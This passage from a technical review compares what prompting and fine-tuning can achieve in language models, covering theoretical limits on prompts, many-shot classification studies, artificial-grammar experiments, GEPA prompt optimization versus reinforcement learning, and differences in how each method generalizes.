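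They show that this number grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length. A prompt that lists the pairs already achieves linear growth if the model can use the list, so no other encoding can improve on it by more than a constant factor. This is mildly encouraging for many-shot prompting, because a list of examples is then a reasonably efficient way to use the context.

Their other main result is a limit that holds for prompts of any length. Every transformer has a number *K* that depends on its weights and the size of its token vectors. Once the number of inputs exceeds *K*, the proportion of possible output lists that prompts can produce falls exponentially as the number of inputs grows.

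Roughly speaking, attention averages over the prompt, so the effect of a very long prompt depends more on the mix of its token vectors than on their number. At any fixed precision, a model can distinguish only finitely many mixes. Suppose it can distinguish 10¹⁰⁰ mixes and each input has 1,000 possible outputs. For 34 inputs, there are 10¹⁰² possible lists of outputs, with one output per input, so prompts can produce at most 1% of them. Each additional input divides that limit by 1,000.

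How restrictive the cap is depends on *K*. The proof relies on a bound on how strongly attention responds to changes in the prompt, and this bound grows exponentially with the square of the token vectors' size. For a real model, *K* may therefore be far larger than any dataset people would put in a prompt. Fine-tuned models also have limited memory, because they have finitely many weights of finite precision. But unlike prompting, fine-tuning can change the weights that *K* depends on.

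Meyer and colleagues also strengthen the one-layer result by removing the conditions that Wang and colleagues needed. For any two inputs, the pairs of outputs that prompts can produce lie close to a hyperplane, which has one dimension fewer than the space of all pairs, so a randomly chosen pair of targets is very likely one that no prompt can produce.

### Hard prompts with very long answers

Yu and colleagues prove limits that apply specifically to text. They define a task as a list of queries with their correct answers, and a prompt solves it if the average loss is below a chosen level. As in our definition of reach, one prompt has to work for every query.

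Their most general result is that for some sets of queries, every transformer has at least one set of answers that no prompt can make it produce. The proof needs only two queries of equal length. The correct answer to one is a long text *y* followed by token 1, and the correct answer to the other is *y* followed by token 2.

There are finitely many prompts of up to *N* tokens, and each can give high probability to only finitely many pairs of answers. So for some text *y* of at least *N* tokens, none of these prompts works, and a suitable prompt must be longer than *N* tokens. The query then sits between a very long prompt and a very long answer, and its share of attention is so small that the model's final probabilities are almost the same for both queries. If they were identical, the probability of token 1 after one query and of token 2 after the other would sum to at most 1, so they could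 not both exceed 0.5. Yu and colleagues allow for a small difference and show that the two probabilities average at most 0.55.

The theorem covers only prompts whose length is at most some power of the answer's length. The proof does not seem to need this restriction, but it does need answers of unlimited length. Yu and colleagues show that if answers have a maximum length, a designer who knows the queries can build a transformer that has a suitable prompt for every set of answers, so the theorem does not conflict with the existence theorems.

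Fine-tuning has an advantage here because the trainer can choose the weights after seeing *y*. Larger key and query weights let the model keep most of its attention on the query even after a long answer. Frozen weights put a fixed limit on how strongly one token can stand out from the rest, whatever the prompt.

### Short prompts and long answers

Yu and colleagues also show that a short prompt has little effect on the average loss over a long answer. They compare the model's output after *i* tokens of the answer, with and without the prompt, and find that the difference is at most about *C* · len(*P*)/*i*, where *C* depends on the model. (The exact bound has a power of *i* slightly below 1.) With *C* = 1 and a ten-token prompt, this bound averages about 0.52 over a 100-token answer and about 0.01 over a 10,000-token answer.

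This limits prompting less than it seems to, because the comparison takes the earlier part of the answer as given, and a prompt can have a large effect by changing that part. Suppose the prompt is "Answer in French" and the answer is 10,000 tokens long. The prompt might raise the probability of a French opening from one in a million to nearly 1. That lowers the total loss by 13.8, but the loss per token by only 0.0014. After a page of French, the model would probably continue in French even without the prompt. The change is negligible by the theorem's measure, although the prompted model writes entirely different answers.

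A counting argument in the same work avoids this problem. The 10⁵⁰ ten-token prompts from our earlier example are far fewer than the 10⁵⁰⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens. For a given query, each prompt can give at most two answers a probability of 0.5 or more, so nearly all answers stay below that probability whichever prompt is used. But nearly all of those answers are meaningless strings that nobody would want.

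### Prompts far longer than the task

At the other extreme, Yu and colleagues find that a sufficiently long prompt makes the model ignore the query. With such a prompt, if two queries have the same length and the same last token, the model gives any answer almost the same probability after either one. When a task has *N* such queries with *N* different answers, the average loss is then at least about ln *N*, the same as from guessing at random among the answers.

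The explanation is again the query's share of attention. In a given model, there is a largest possible value *s* for the size of an attention score. A query token's weight can then be at most exp(2*s*) times that of a prompt token. As the prompt grows, the query's total share must eventually fall towards zero. The proof shows that this holds through all the layers, and that the loss on an answer *y* differs between queries *x* and *x*′ by at most

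*C* · (len(*y*) + 1)(len(*x*) + len(*y*)) / len(*P*)

For a 20-token query and a 30-token answer, the bound falls to 0.1 when the prompt has 15,500 × *C* tokens. If *C* were 1, many current prompts would be long enough. But *C* includes factors such as exp(2*s*) and compounds from layer to layer. When *s* = 5, one such factor is exp(10), which alone raises the required length to about 340 million tokens, far more than a million-token window can hold. Yu and colleagues give no values of *C* for a real model.

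The bound guarantees only that the query eventually loses its influence as the prompt grows, and in a real model this could happen at much shorter lengths. But models in the 2024 study from KAIST and Google DeepMind gained accuracy from added examples, which they could not have done if the query had no influence. The theorem therefore probably does not describe behavior at today's context lengths, and the claim by Yu and colleagues that hard prompts have no scaling law is better read as applying to prompts of unlimited length.

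Their own experiment also shows weaker effects than the theorem might suggest. They gave four models 90 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, with different kinds of prompt. The short prompt asked for a strict step-by-step proof. Another prompt contained a hint for the problem at hand, compressed from its solution to about a tenth of the length. The longest contained the hints for all 90 problems at once. This table shows how many problems each model solved on the first attempt:

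| Prompt | Qwen-7B | Qwen-14B | LLaMA-70B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 19 | 30 | 59 |
| Short instruction | 12 | 19 | 30 | 59 |
| Hint for this problem | 42 | 72 | 75 | 84 |
| Hints for all 90 problems | 30 | 61 | 59 | 77 |

With all 90 hints, the models did worse than with the right hint alone, and some of the additional errors came from following a hint for another problem. But they still solved many more problems than with no prompt, which they could not have done if they had ignored the question. This gain is weak evidence about prompting in general, because the hints came from the solutions. With the short instruction, the models solved no additional problems, although their first error tended to come later in the answer.

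### Counting prompts and weight updates

The number of possible text prompts limits how many behaviors prompting can reach, regardless of attention or the model's constants. With a vocabulary of 131,072 (2¹⁷) tokens, each token carries 17 bits, so a prompt of one million tokens holds 17 million bits, or about 2 megabytes. A rank-16 LoRA update to about 300 matrices, each with 4,096 rows and columns, has about 40 million parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, it holds about 640 million bits, or 80 megabytes.

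Each prompt gives a fixed model one behavior, so million-token prompts can produce at most 2^(17 million) different behaviors. The LoRA update has 2^(640 million) possible settings. If every setting produced a different behavior, these prompts could reach only a tiny fraction of them.

Many settings produce the same behavior. For example, doubling every entry of *B* and halving every entry of *A* leaves the product *BA* unchanged. Many other settings produce behaviors that differ too little to matter. The two figures are therefore upper limits on how many distinct behaviors each method can produce. They do not measure how many either method produces in practice, or how many of those are useful.

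Counting bits rules out some behaviors for prompting. Suppose a developer assigns one of two labels at random to each of 20 million account numbers and fine-tunes a model to memorize them. The table contains 20 million bits, or half a bit per LoRA parameter. For most such tables, no million-token prompt can reproduce every label, because the prompt holds only 17 million bits. Fine-tuning can therefore do something that prompting at this length cannot, if the update can store the table. If the prompted model may get one label in ten wrong, the minimum falls to about 10.6 million bits, and counting no longer rules out a prompt that works.

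A prompt's capacity depends heavily on whether it is restricted to text. With 4,096 16-bit numbers per vector, fewer than 10,000 soft-prompt vectors hold as many bits as the LoRA update. That capacity is useful only if the model can respond to what the vectors encode, and the attention limits for soft prompts still apply.

Most fine-tuning does not involve random tables, and the training data limit how many behaviors it can produce. If a developer always uses the same starting model, training procedure and random seed, the dataset completely determines the fine-tuned model. There are no more one-million-token datasets than one-million-token prompts, so these datasets cannot produce more behaviors than there are prompts. Allowing any 32-bit random seed adds only as much information as two more tokens. Using all 640 million bits of the LoRA update would require at least 38 million tokens of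 training data. Counting alone therefore cannot refute the data claim for a dataset that fits in the context window.

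## Task accuracy of prompting and fine-tuning compared

To find out how closely a real prompted model matches a fine-tuned one, researchers have to test both on the same task, because a count of possible prompts cannot show this. They nearly always compare accuracy. Two models with equal accuracy may still behave differently, but a difference in accuracy sets a minimum on how often their answers differ. If a prompted model gets 89% of queries right and a fine-tuned model gets 80%, they must give different answers to at least 9% of the queries. A large gap is therefore evidence against the claim that prompting can reach the fine-tuned model's behavior, even when the prompted model is more accurate.

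### What a fair comparison requires

Published comparisons disagree about whether prompting or fine-tuning is more accurate. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) attribute the disagreement to inconsistent experiments. They argue that a fair comparison needs a precisely defined task, a score that means the same thing for both methods, and the same model and examples, with each method run at its best setting.

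Studies on both sides have broken these conditions. Some that favored fine-tuning used different numbers of examples for the two methods, or different models. In one that favored prompting, Yin and colleagues trained for only one pass through the data. In experiments by Ghosh and colleagues, Llama-3 models did best after a median of 37 passes and Llama-2 models after a median of 7.5, which suggests that a single pass could make fine-tuning look much worse than it is.

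Ghosh and colleagues also list the study by Bertsch and colleagues among those that favored prompting because they stopped training too soon. This seems unfair, because Bertsch and colleagues measured their fine-tuned models at convergence, when further training no longer helps, and found that fine-tuning often outperforms prompting when it has enough data.

Prompts have settings too, such as the order of the examples. When Bertsch and colleagues put 1,169 examples from one dataset in a prompt, grouping them by label lowered accuracy by 25.7 percentage points compared with a random order. Changing from one random order to another has less effect, particularly in long prompts. Reshuffling 1,000 examples changed less than half as many predictions as reshuffling ten. Most of their scores are averages over ten random shuffles, which is reasonable for testing the data claim. But the pretrained-model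 claim is about the best prompt, and a random shuffle is unlikely to produce it.

### Early results with hundreds or thousands of examples

*Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) was one of the first studies of very long prompts. Its tasks included translation, flipped labels and numerical functions. Zou, Khalifa and Wang write in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (2024) that additional examples generally improved performance in the study, but that it tested only Gemini 1.5 Pro.

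Flipped labels are a demanding test because the examples contradict what the model learned in pretraining. According to Ghosh and colleagues, Wei and colleagues found in 2023 that larger models are better at following such examples. A model's size therefore probably determines whether several hundred restaurant reviews with flipped labels can make it call complaints "positive", so a failure in a small model would be weak evidence about a large one.

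Bertsch and colleagues studied ordinary classification in more detail. They used several versions of Llama-2-7B, whose original context window holds about 4,000 tokens, along with Mistral-7B and Qwen 2.5-7B. The tasks range from sorting questions into 6 types to assigning requests to one of 151 categories, such as "meal suggestion". This table shows the best accuracy with randomly chosen examples, in percent:

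| Dataset | Labels | Llama-2, 4k window | Llama-2, 80k window | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 6 | 82.3 | 90.0 | 94.7 |
| TREC-fine | 50 | 61.4 | 77.2 | 83.4 |
| NLU | 68 | 76.9 | 87.5 | 88.6 |
| Banking-77 | 77 | 56.4 | 88.1 | 88.6 |
| Clinic-150 | 151 | 60.9 | 89.3 | 93.2 |

The 80k version had extra training on long texts, so the difference between the two Llama-2 columns is not due to the examples alone. But within that version, increasing the examples from 10 to 1,000 raised accuracy by an average of 36.8 points, and by 50.8 points on one dataset. A prompt with 10 examples leaves out most of the 151 categories in Clinic-150.

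To compare prompting with fine-tuning, the researchers trained Llama-2-7B on varying amounts of the same data, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning. With few examples, prompting generally beat LoRA. On most datasets, LoRA never caught up with the longest prompts, even when it had more examples. Full fine-tuning usually achieved the highest accuracy, but only with far more examples than the prompt could hold. On Clinic-150, neither kind of fine-tuning beat prompting whenever both had the same number of examples. The researchers suggest that a classifier with so many labels needs more training data.

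These results are mixed evidence for the data claim. Long prompts do at least as well as LoRA on several tasks, so the model could learn those tasks with its weights frozen. But where the methods' accuracies differ by several points, they cannot be producing the same behavior. Small gaps are hard to interpret because each test used only 250 queries. At 90% accuracy, the standard error from the choice of queries is about 1.9 points, and averaging over shuffles of the examples does not reduce it.

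Full fine-tuning's advantage from extra data may also have been temporary. It came from examples that did not fit in an 80,000-token window, but all five datasets would fit in a million-token window. Repeating the experiment with a newer model would show whether the advantage persists when the prompt contains every example.

### A controlled test with artificial languages

Ghosh and colleagues tried to meet all their conditions by using invented languages. In one of them, every string is made of short pieces of digits: 3 1 or 1 2 3, 6 5 or 6 4 5, and 8 7 or 9 8 7. Other rules determine the order of the pieces. For example, 8 7 6 5 3 1 can be part of a valid string, but 8 7 6 5 3 2 cannot, because a 2 can only appear between a 1 and a 3. A program generates strings by choosing between rules at random, so researchers know exactly which strings are valid and how probable each one is. A typical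 string has about 50 tokens.

The team tested 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. Each received between 1 and 1,024 example strings, as far as its context window allowed. Fine-tuning changed all the weights and ran for 50 passes, and the team kept the best pass. For prompting, they listed the same strings one after another without instructions, and also tried repeating the list up to 16 times. They ran every experiment with three random sets of examples and tested on 1,024 new strings.

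The test compares each model's losses on valid strings and on invalid ones made from them by adding, deleting or replacing a single token. A model that has learned the language should assign valid strings a lower loss. The score, called AUC, is the probability that a random valid string has a lower loss than a random invalid one. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and guessing would score 0.5. For example, if two valid strings have losses of 0.40 and 0.60 and two invalid strings have losses of 0.50 and 0.70, the valid string has the lower loss in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

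The researchers prefer AUC to the loss on valid strings because that loss can fall without the model learning the language. In their experiments, more examples also lowered the loss on strings with one error. They also argue that the raw losses of a prompted model and a fine-tuned one are not comparable, since the inputs and weights differ. I think the raw probabilities are more informative for measuring which behaviors prompting can reach. AUC depends only on how a model ranks strings, so two models could both score 0.99 while giving the same strings very different probabilities.

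#### In-distribution results

With enough examples, such as 512, every fine-tuned model scored above 0.99. Scores from prompting varied much more. With up to 32 examples, the average by model family was 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral, 0.77 for Llama-2, 0.69 for Gemma, 0.64 for Opt, 0.61 for Pythia and 0.59 for Llama-3. The researchers stopped at 32 because some models' context windows can't fit more.

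The scores of 0.99 and 0.78 are not directly comparable, because fine-tuning had 16 times as many examples. But fine-tuning also scored higher in most models when both methods had the same number of examples, and its lead grew as that number increased. In Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, prompting scored almost as high as fine-tuning. Newer and larger models were not always better at learning from the prompt. Llama-2-7B scored higher than Llama-3.1-8B, and Mistral-7B scored higher than the 12-billion-parameter Mistral model.

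Fine-tuned models usually improved over several passes through the data, whereas listing the examples more than once in the prompt lowered performance. Fine-tuning can apparently get more out of a small dataset by going over it again.

Adding new examples to the prompt did not always help. Ghosh and colleagues compared the loss on new strings with the loss on strings already in the prompt, which a model could in principle copy. They argue that the model cannot improve further once the two losses are equal. Most models reached this point. In Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which have 128,000-token windows, both losses later rose. Llama-2 and Opt models filled their context windows before the losses became equal.

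#### Sensitivity to the choice of tokens

The team also kept the grammar the same and replaced the digits with Latin letters or with tokens that models had barely seen in pretraining. Prompting performed worst with the rare tokens, and changing the tokens affected it more than changing the grammar did. Fine-tuning was much less sensitive.

This fits the view that prompting depends on what pretraining taught. A prompted model has to use its existing token vectors, and pretraining may have left those of rare tokens nearly useless. Full fine-tuning can change these vectors. This weakens the data claim for tasks with unusual symbols, although a prompt writer could often replace those symbols with familiar ones.

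#### Similarity of the two methods

For each model, Ghosh and colleagues calculated the correlation between its losses under prompting and under fine-tuning on the same test strings. A high correlation means that the same strings are easy or hard under both methods, so it comes closer than accuracy to measuring whether prompting can reach the same behaviors as fine-tuning. The correlations were positive but below 0.8, and they tended to fall as the number of examples rose.

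The falling correlation suggests that at least one method learns to separate valid from invalid strings without recovering their true probabilities, since the two methods' losses would agree perfectly if both recovered them. This is evidence against the data claim even in models where prompting and fine-tuning have similar scores. It is not conclusive, because a fair test would also compare two fine-tuning runs with each other.

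#### Out-of-distribution results and natural language

The researchers tested the models on unfamiliar languages, which they made by changing one to five rules of the grammar the models had learned. Prompting and fine-tuning performed about equally on these languages, and both did well only when a single rule had changed. Fine-tuning therefore had an advantage only on the original language.

On natural language, however, Ghosh and colleagues found fine-tuning better for both familiar and unfamiliar genres of text. They used MNLI, a dataset for testing whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, which Mosbach and colleagues had used earlier. They attribute the difference in results to the dataset, because a change of genre may not be much of a change for the model. They also suspect that some models saw MNLI in pretraining. Both explanations are plausible, but results on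 digit strings may also not carry over to ordinary tasks.

#### Limits of the experiment

Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one class of grammar, did not search extensively for the best learning rate or batch size, and left out LoRA. They also note that their models had not been trained to follow instructions.

None of the models had more than 13 billion parameters. The researchers expect fine-tuning to keep its lead in larger models because, they say, both methods improve with size, but in their own results size improved only prompting. Fine-tuned models already score above 0.99, which leaves almost no room to improve, so a large enough prompted model might catch up.

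They also left out all instructions, because different models may interpret the same wording differently. This makes the comparison cleaner, but it means they tested only prompts made of examples. The grammar described above has just 21 short rules. A prompt that stated them might work better than 1,000 strings, at least in a model that can follow instructions. The experiment is therefore good evidence against the data claim for small models but little evidence about the pretrained-model claim.

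### Tasks that stop gaining as prompts lengthen

Zou and colleagues tested which kinds of task benefit from longer prompts. They gave 12 models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro and open models with 3.8 to 123 billion parameters, prompts of 1,000 to 128,000 tokens. As examples were added, classification improved steadily in every model up to moderate prompt lengths, and summarization improved at a slowing rate. Performance on translation and multiple-choice science questions improved little. In mathematics, additional examples helped only if they included step-by-step solutions and the model was strong.

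To see why, the team removed the 10% of examples most similar to each query and, separately, the 10% least similar, then compared the two accuracies as a ratio. For example, if accuracy is 80% without the dissimilar examples and 64% without the similar ones, the ratio is 1.25, which indicates that the model relies on a few close matches. Ratios were high for classification but near 1 for mathematics, summarization and most reasoning tasks, where similar examples mattered no more than others.

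Zou and colleagues used this distinction to build a benchmark called ManyICLBench. It has five tasks that depend on similar examples, four of them classification, and eleven that do not. The table shows average scores on both groups for four of the models:

| Model | Similar examples matter: 1k tokens | 64k | 128k | Similar examples matter little: 1k tokens | 64k | 128k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
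| GLM-4-9B | 31.6 | 72.2 | 72.9 | 40.5 | 38.9 | 39.1 |
| Qwen2-72B | 36.4 | 77.5 | 77.5 | 48.0 | 48.0 | 48.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 38.8 | 78.5 | 65.6 | 53.3 | 54.4 | 18.6 |
| Mistral-Large | 49.2 | 77.8 | 61.9 | 61.5 | 50.0 | 16.7 |

In the first group, scores rose by roughly 30 to 40 points between 1,000 and 64,000 tokens. In the second, they barely rose, and two models' scores fell sharply at 128,000 tokens. Llama-3.1-70B began repeating itself in its mathematical reasoning and made arithmetic errors it had avoided with shorter prompts. Zou and colleagues suspect it had too little training on very long inputs, because the long-context examples in its fine-tuning data reportedly averaged only about 38,000 tokens.

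Zou and colleagues repeated examples when a dataset had too few to fill the window, which may have contributed to the flat scores, since Ghosh and colleagues found that repetition can reduce performance. Zou and colleagues also did not fine-tune any models. Example solutions may teach little mathematics through either prompting or fine-tuning, in which case the flat mathematics scores are not evidence of a gap between the two.

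Bertsch and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about classification. They restricted attention so that each example in the prompt could attend only to nearby ones, while the query could still attend to all of them. Accuracy hardly changed. The model therefore seems mostly to find relevant examples when it processes the query, rather than work out a general rule by comparing distant examples. This resembles the lookup table in Hsu and Lai's construction. If so, the model should differ from a fine-tuned one on queries with no close match in the prompt.

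Long prompts can also improve performance on images and other non-text inputs. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro improved roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of examples on 9 of 10 datasets. GPT-4o's gains were less stable. With logarithmic growth, if going from 10 examples to 100 adds five points, gaining another five requires 1,000 examples.

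### Searching for a better prompt

Training examples are only one kind of prompt, and probably not the best kind for many tasks. Prompt optimization automatically searches for better wording and can use any text, so it tests the pretrained-model claim more directly than a list of examples does.

A prominent method is GEPA, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, compared with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and the trainer changes its weights to make successful attempts more likely. GEPA also learns from attempts but changes only the prompt. It works as follows:

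1. Start with a simple prompt and set aside some of the training problems for validation.
2. Pick a prompt from the current pool and run it on a small batch of the other training problems, recording the model's reasoning, its scores and any written feedback, such as error messages from a compiler.
3. Have a language model read these records, work out what went wrong and write a revised prompt.
4. Run the revised prompt on the same batch. If the average score improves, add the prompt to the pool and score it on the validation problems.
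5. Repeat until the budget of attempts runs out, then return the prompt with the best average validation score.

In step 2, GEPA picks a prompt at random, with probability proportional to the number of validation problems it is best on. Suppose prompt A solves problems 1 and 2, B solves only problem 3, and C solves only problem 1. GEPA drops C because A solves problem 1 as well as problem 2. It then picks A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3. B stays in the pool despite its lower average because it may contain a useful idea that A lacks.

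GEPA can produce detailed prompts. In a system that searches Wikipedia twice before answering a question, the starting prompt for the second search was one sentence naming the inputs and the output. GEPA turned it into more than a page of advice. For example, if the first document gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the next search should target the region.

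#### Comparison with reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, on six tasks, including mathematics, multi-step question answering and instruction following. On Qwen3 8B, GEPA scored 6% higher than GRPO on average and up to 20% higher. The abstract of the 2026 conference version, *GEPA* (Agrawal, 2026), gives the gains as 6 percentage points on average and up to 19. GRPO used 24,000 attempts per task, and GEPA used up to 35 times fewer, which would be about 690 at the fewest.

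This is strong evidence that searching over prompts can be more efficient than changing weights when attempts are limited, but weaker evidence about the best that each method can do. Agrawal and colleagues mention that recent work with GRPO has used up to hundreds of thousands of attempts, so 24,000 may not have been enough for GRPO to reach its best performance. The methods also learned from different information, since GEPA could read error messages and written explanations while GRPO received only a number for each attempt.

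GEPA can outscore GRPO without its prompt reproducing the behavior of the GRPO-trained model. On the task with the largest gap, the two must have given results of different quality on many queries. The comparison also does not show whether any prompt can match a model that has been trained until reinforcement learning no longer improves it.

#### Later studies of GEPA

Later work confirms that GEPA can help but suggests that some of the gains come from simple changes. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) tested GEPA on MATH-500, a set of math problems, with a DeepSeek reasoning model. GEPA raised accuracy from 85.2% to 90.8%, a statistically significant gain, while a handwritten prompt raised it by a nonsignificant 2 points. A comparison of outputs before and after optimization showed that the new prompt made the model follow the answer key's format.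 For example, it required exact values instead of decimals, so answers that had previously been nearly right were counted as matches.

The model probably did not become better at mathematics in these cases, so the gain is poor evidence that a prompt can teach a new skill. Fine-tuning often improves scores in the same way, and format is part of behavior under our definition, so this is not an objection to prompting itself. The result comes from one optimization run, and according to the study, another run might turn out differently.

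Prompting can also exceed GEPA's scores. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) describes GEPA variants that evaluate several revisions at once and run fewer full validations (20 instead of 30). These variants had the best results in 7 of 10 combinations of model and dataset. If a better search finds better prompts, an earlier search's failure does not prove that no good prompt existed.

Optimized prompts can also overfit, scoring well on the problems used to write them without conveying a rule that applies to others. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise an AI agent's instructions using GEPA as the agent worked on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 after the first group of tasks and 195 after the second, mostly from added lessons about individual tasks. Some details appeared to be specific to the training problems, and the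 prompt lowered performance on other tasks.

### Combining prompt and weight optimization

If prompting and fine-tuning produced the same improvements, combining them should add little to the accuracy of the better method at its best. *Fine-Tuning and Prompt Optimization* (Soylu, Potts and Khattab, 2024) tested combinations of the two on multi-step questions from HotPotQA, grade-school arithmetic from GSM8K, and classifying iris flowers from their measurements.

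Their models taught themselves. Each model attempted the training problems, and the researchers kept the transcripts of correct attempts. To optimize the prompt, they tried different sets of these transcripts as worked examples and chose the set with the best validation score. To optimize the weights, they used LoRA to train the model on its own correct transcripts. The table gives the best accuracy from one or two rounds of a single method and from any of three combinations of both:

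| Model and task | Original | Prompt only | Weights only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, HotPotQA | 17.2 | 33.8 | 24.0 | 37.6 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 40.3 | 47.7 | 42.8 | 48.3 |
| Mistral-7B, Iris | 26.0 | 59.3 | 38.0 | 66.7 |
| Llama-2-7B, HotPotQA | 13.2 | 33.3 | 13.0 | 34.8 |
| Llama-2-7B, GSM8K | 24.0 | 26.0 | 24.1 | 27.3 |
| Llama-2-7B, Iris | 0.0 | 64.0 | n/a | 65.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, HotPotQA | 31.6 | 46.9 | 34.8 | 46.7 |
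| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 72.7 | 77.9 | 75.1 | 78.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, Iris | 48.0 | 82.0 | 39.3 | 79.3 |

A combination did best in seven of the nine cases, but several of the gains are tiny. The Iris test set has 50 flowers, so Llama-2's improvement from 64.0 to 65.3 amounts to less than one flower per run. The combinations also have a slight advantage because the best of three is compared with methods that have only two versions. The gains for Mistral on HotPotQA and Iris are larger and harder to dismiss.

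Prompt optimization beat weight optimization wherever both had a score, but this was a weak test of fine-tuning because the models trained only on problems they could already solve. Llama-2 solved almost no Iris problems with its original prompt, so it had no usable training data. Fine-tuning on correct answers supplied by people might have done much better. Soylu and colleagues acknowledge that the only fine-tuning method they tried was LoRA.

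The gains from combining prompting and fine-tuning could mean that some behaviors require changing the model's weights, or that the prompt search missed a good prompt. The latter is quite possible, because the search considered only sets of worked examples that the model had written itself. The results show that the methods complement each other in practice, but they don't settle whether prompting a pretrained model can produce every behavior that fine-tuning can.

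Newer work combines prompting and fine-tuning in one training process. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) treats a prompt optimized with GEPA as "fast weights" alongside the model's ordinary weights. *P^2O* (2026) uses optimized prompts to get better answers from a model, then trains the model to give similar answers without the prompt, a technique called context distillation.

In P^2O, the model averaged 24.4% on a set of hard problems with prompts written by a stronger model and 16.2% with prompts it wrote itself. But training transferred only a fraction of the gain from the stronger model's prompts into the weights. P^2O attributes this to the prompts eliciting reasoning too unlike what the model could produce on its own. A prompt can therefore produce behavior that a particular training procedure fails to reproduce, and the reverse can happen when a prompt search misses behavior that training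 produces.

### Cost per use and the comparison still missing

Fine-tuning is expensive at the start, but afterward the model only has to process the query. Prompting with examples needs no training, but every query has to attend to the whole prompt, even when the server has stored the prompt's keys and values. At the OpenAI prices mentioned earlier, a stored full-window prompt costs a little under $2 per query, or nearly $20,000 for 10,000 queries.

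Bertsch and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on 4,096 examples may be preferable to prompting with 1,000, even if accuracy is similar. They add that running many specialized models can cost more than running one general model with different prompts. A company with a hundred small tasks might do better with prompts, while one with a single task and millions of queries would probably prefer fine-tuning.

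Optimized prompts can be short, which makes them cheaper to run. Even the 195-line prompt for Terminal-Bench takes up a small fraction of a million-token window. In the MATH-500 experiment, the new prompt also included an instruction to give only the final answer after reasoning, which reduced the average output from 1,104 tokens to 727 and the response time by 30%. Developers pay for the prompt search only once, as with fine-tuning.

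The main gap in the evidence is the lack of comparisons between prompting and fine-tuning on the strongest models. Bertsch and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B up to 3,000 examples from Clinic-150. Accuracy levelled off early, and part of the improvement came from the models learning which labels were valid. But the team did not fine-tune either model, and both are now old. Ghosh and colleagues tested models only up to 13 billion parameters, and the comparison of GEPA with GRPO used an 8-billion-parameter model.

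A better test would use a current model with a million-token window and a dataset that fits in it. Researchers would fine-tune all the model's weights on the dataset, then compare the result with the original model given either the full dataset as a prompt or the best prompt an optimizer can find. To measure whether prompting can reach the fine-tuned behavior, they would need to compare the probabilities the models give to each answer, and repeat the fine-tuning with different random seeds to see how much those probabilities vary between runs. Outsiders cannot run this test on GPT-6 Astra because OpenAI does not offer fine-tuning for it. They could run it on a large open-weight model, though full fine-tuning at that scale would be expensive.

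## How each method generalizes to new cases

Two models can score the same on familiar queries and still answer unfamiliar ones differently. If a model learns differently from prompting than from fine-tuning, such differences should appear even when the model and data are the same. The clearest examples come from Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They used both prompting and fine-tuning to give Gemini 1.5 Flash invented facts, then asked questions whose answers had to be inferred from those facts.

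### Reversals and deductions

The researchers used fictional people or replaced real words with nonsense, so the model could not have learned the answers in pretraining. For fine-tuning, they generally trained the model on the documents for 200 to 1,000 steps. For prompting, they put the whole dataset in the context, or a random eighth of it when the dataset was very large, because the model did worse as the context grew. They took the candidate with the highest probability as the model's answer.

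| Dataset | Training material | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 3,600 examples describing fictional people | Name the person who fits a description | Prompting nearly perfect, fine-tuning near zero |
| Comparisons | 100 statements such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", each in ten examples | Say whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp | Prompting ahead, by less |
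| Syllogisms | 69 pairs of statements | Pick the valid conclusion from six | Prompting far ahead, fine-tuning above chance |
| Hierarchy | 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense names | Reversals, deductions, and questions about categories with only one known fact | Prompting ahead overall, with little gain on the last kind of question |

The celebrity dataset comes from Berglund and colleagues, who named the problem the reversal curse. In the training data, one group of celebrities always has the name before the description, such as "Daphne Barrington" before "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". A second group appears in both orders. The test gives a description from the first group and four names to choose from, so guessing would score 25%. The fine-tuned model scored far below that because it always chose names that had followed a description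 in training. Those names all belong to the second group, so they were wrong.

Fine-tuning did get some reversals right in the hierarchy dataset, probably because other facts supported the same conclusions. For example, learning that eagles have wings may help a model connect eagles with birds even if it has only seen "birds include eagles".

Prompting has weaknesses too. When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, the prompted model did much worse. On some tests, including syllogisms, a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, did worse with the dataset in its context than after fine-tuning. The team also tested an invented procedure for rewriting mathematical expressions, in which, for example, "sin" becomes "meep". Prompting was generally better with few examples, but adding more hardly changed its score, while fine-tuning kept improving. All these results come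 from one family of models, which is now old.

In the celebrity test, the prompted model is nearly always right and the fine-tuned model is nearly always wrong. The data claim clearly fails here, even though prompting gives better answers, because the two models behave so differently. The pretrained-model claim may still hold, because a different prompt might reproduce the fine-tuned model's mistakes. For example, the prompt could list the second group's names and tell the model to choose only from those.

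### Why training can store a fact in one direction

When a sentence is in the context, the query comes after it and can attend to any part of it. A question about the film matches the title's tokens, whose keys and values can carry information about the name that came before. A question about Daphne Barrington matches the name, and the model can continue from there to the description. Pretraining text contains many lookups in both directions, so a large model has usually learned to do both.

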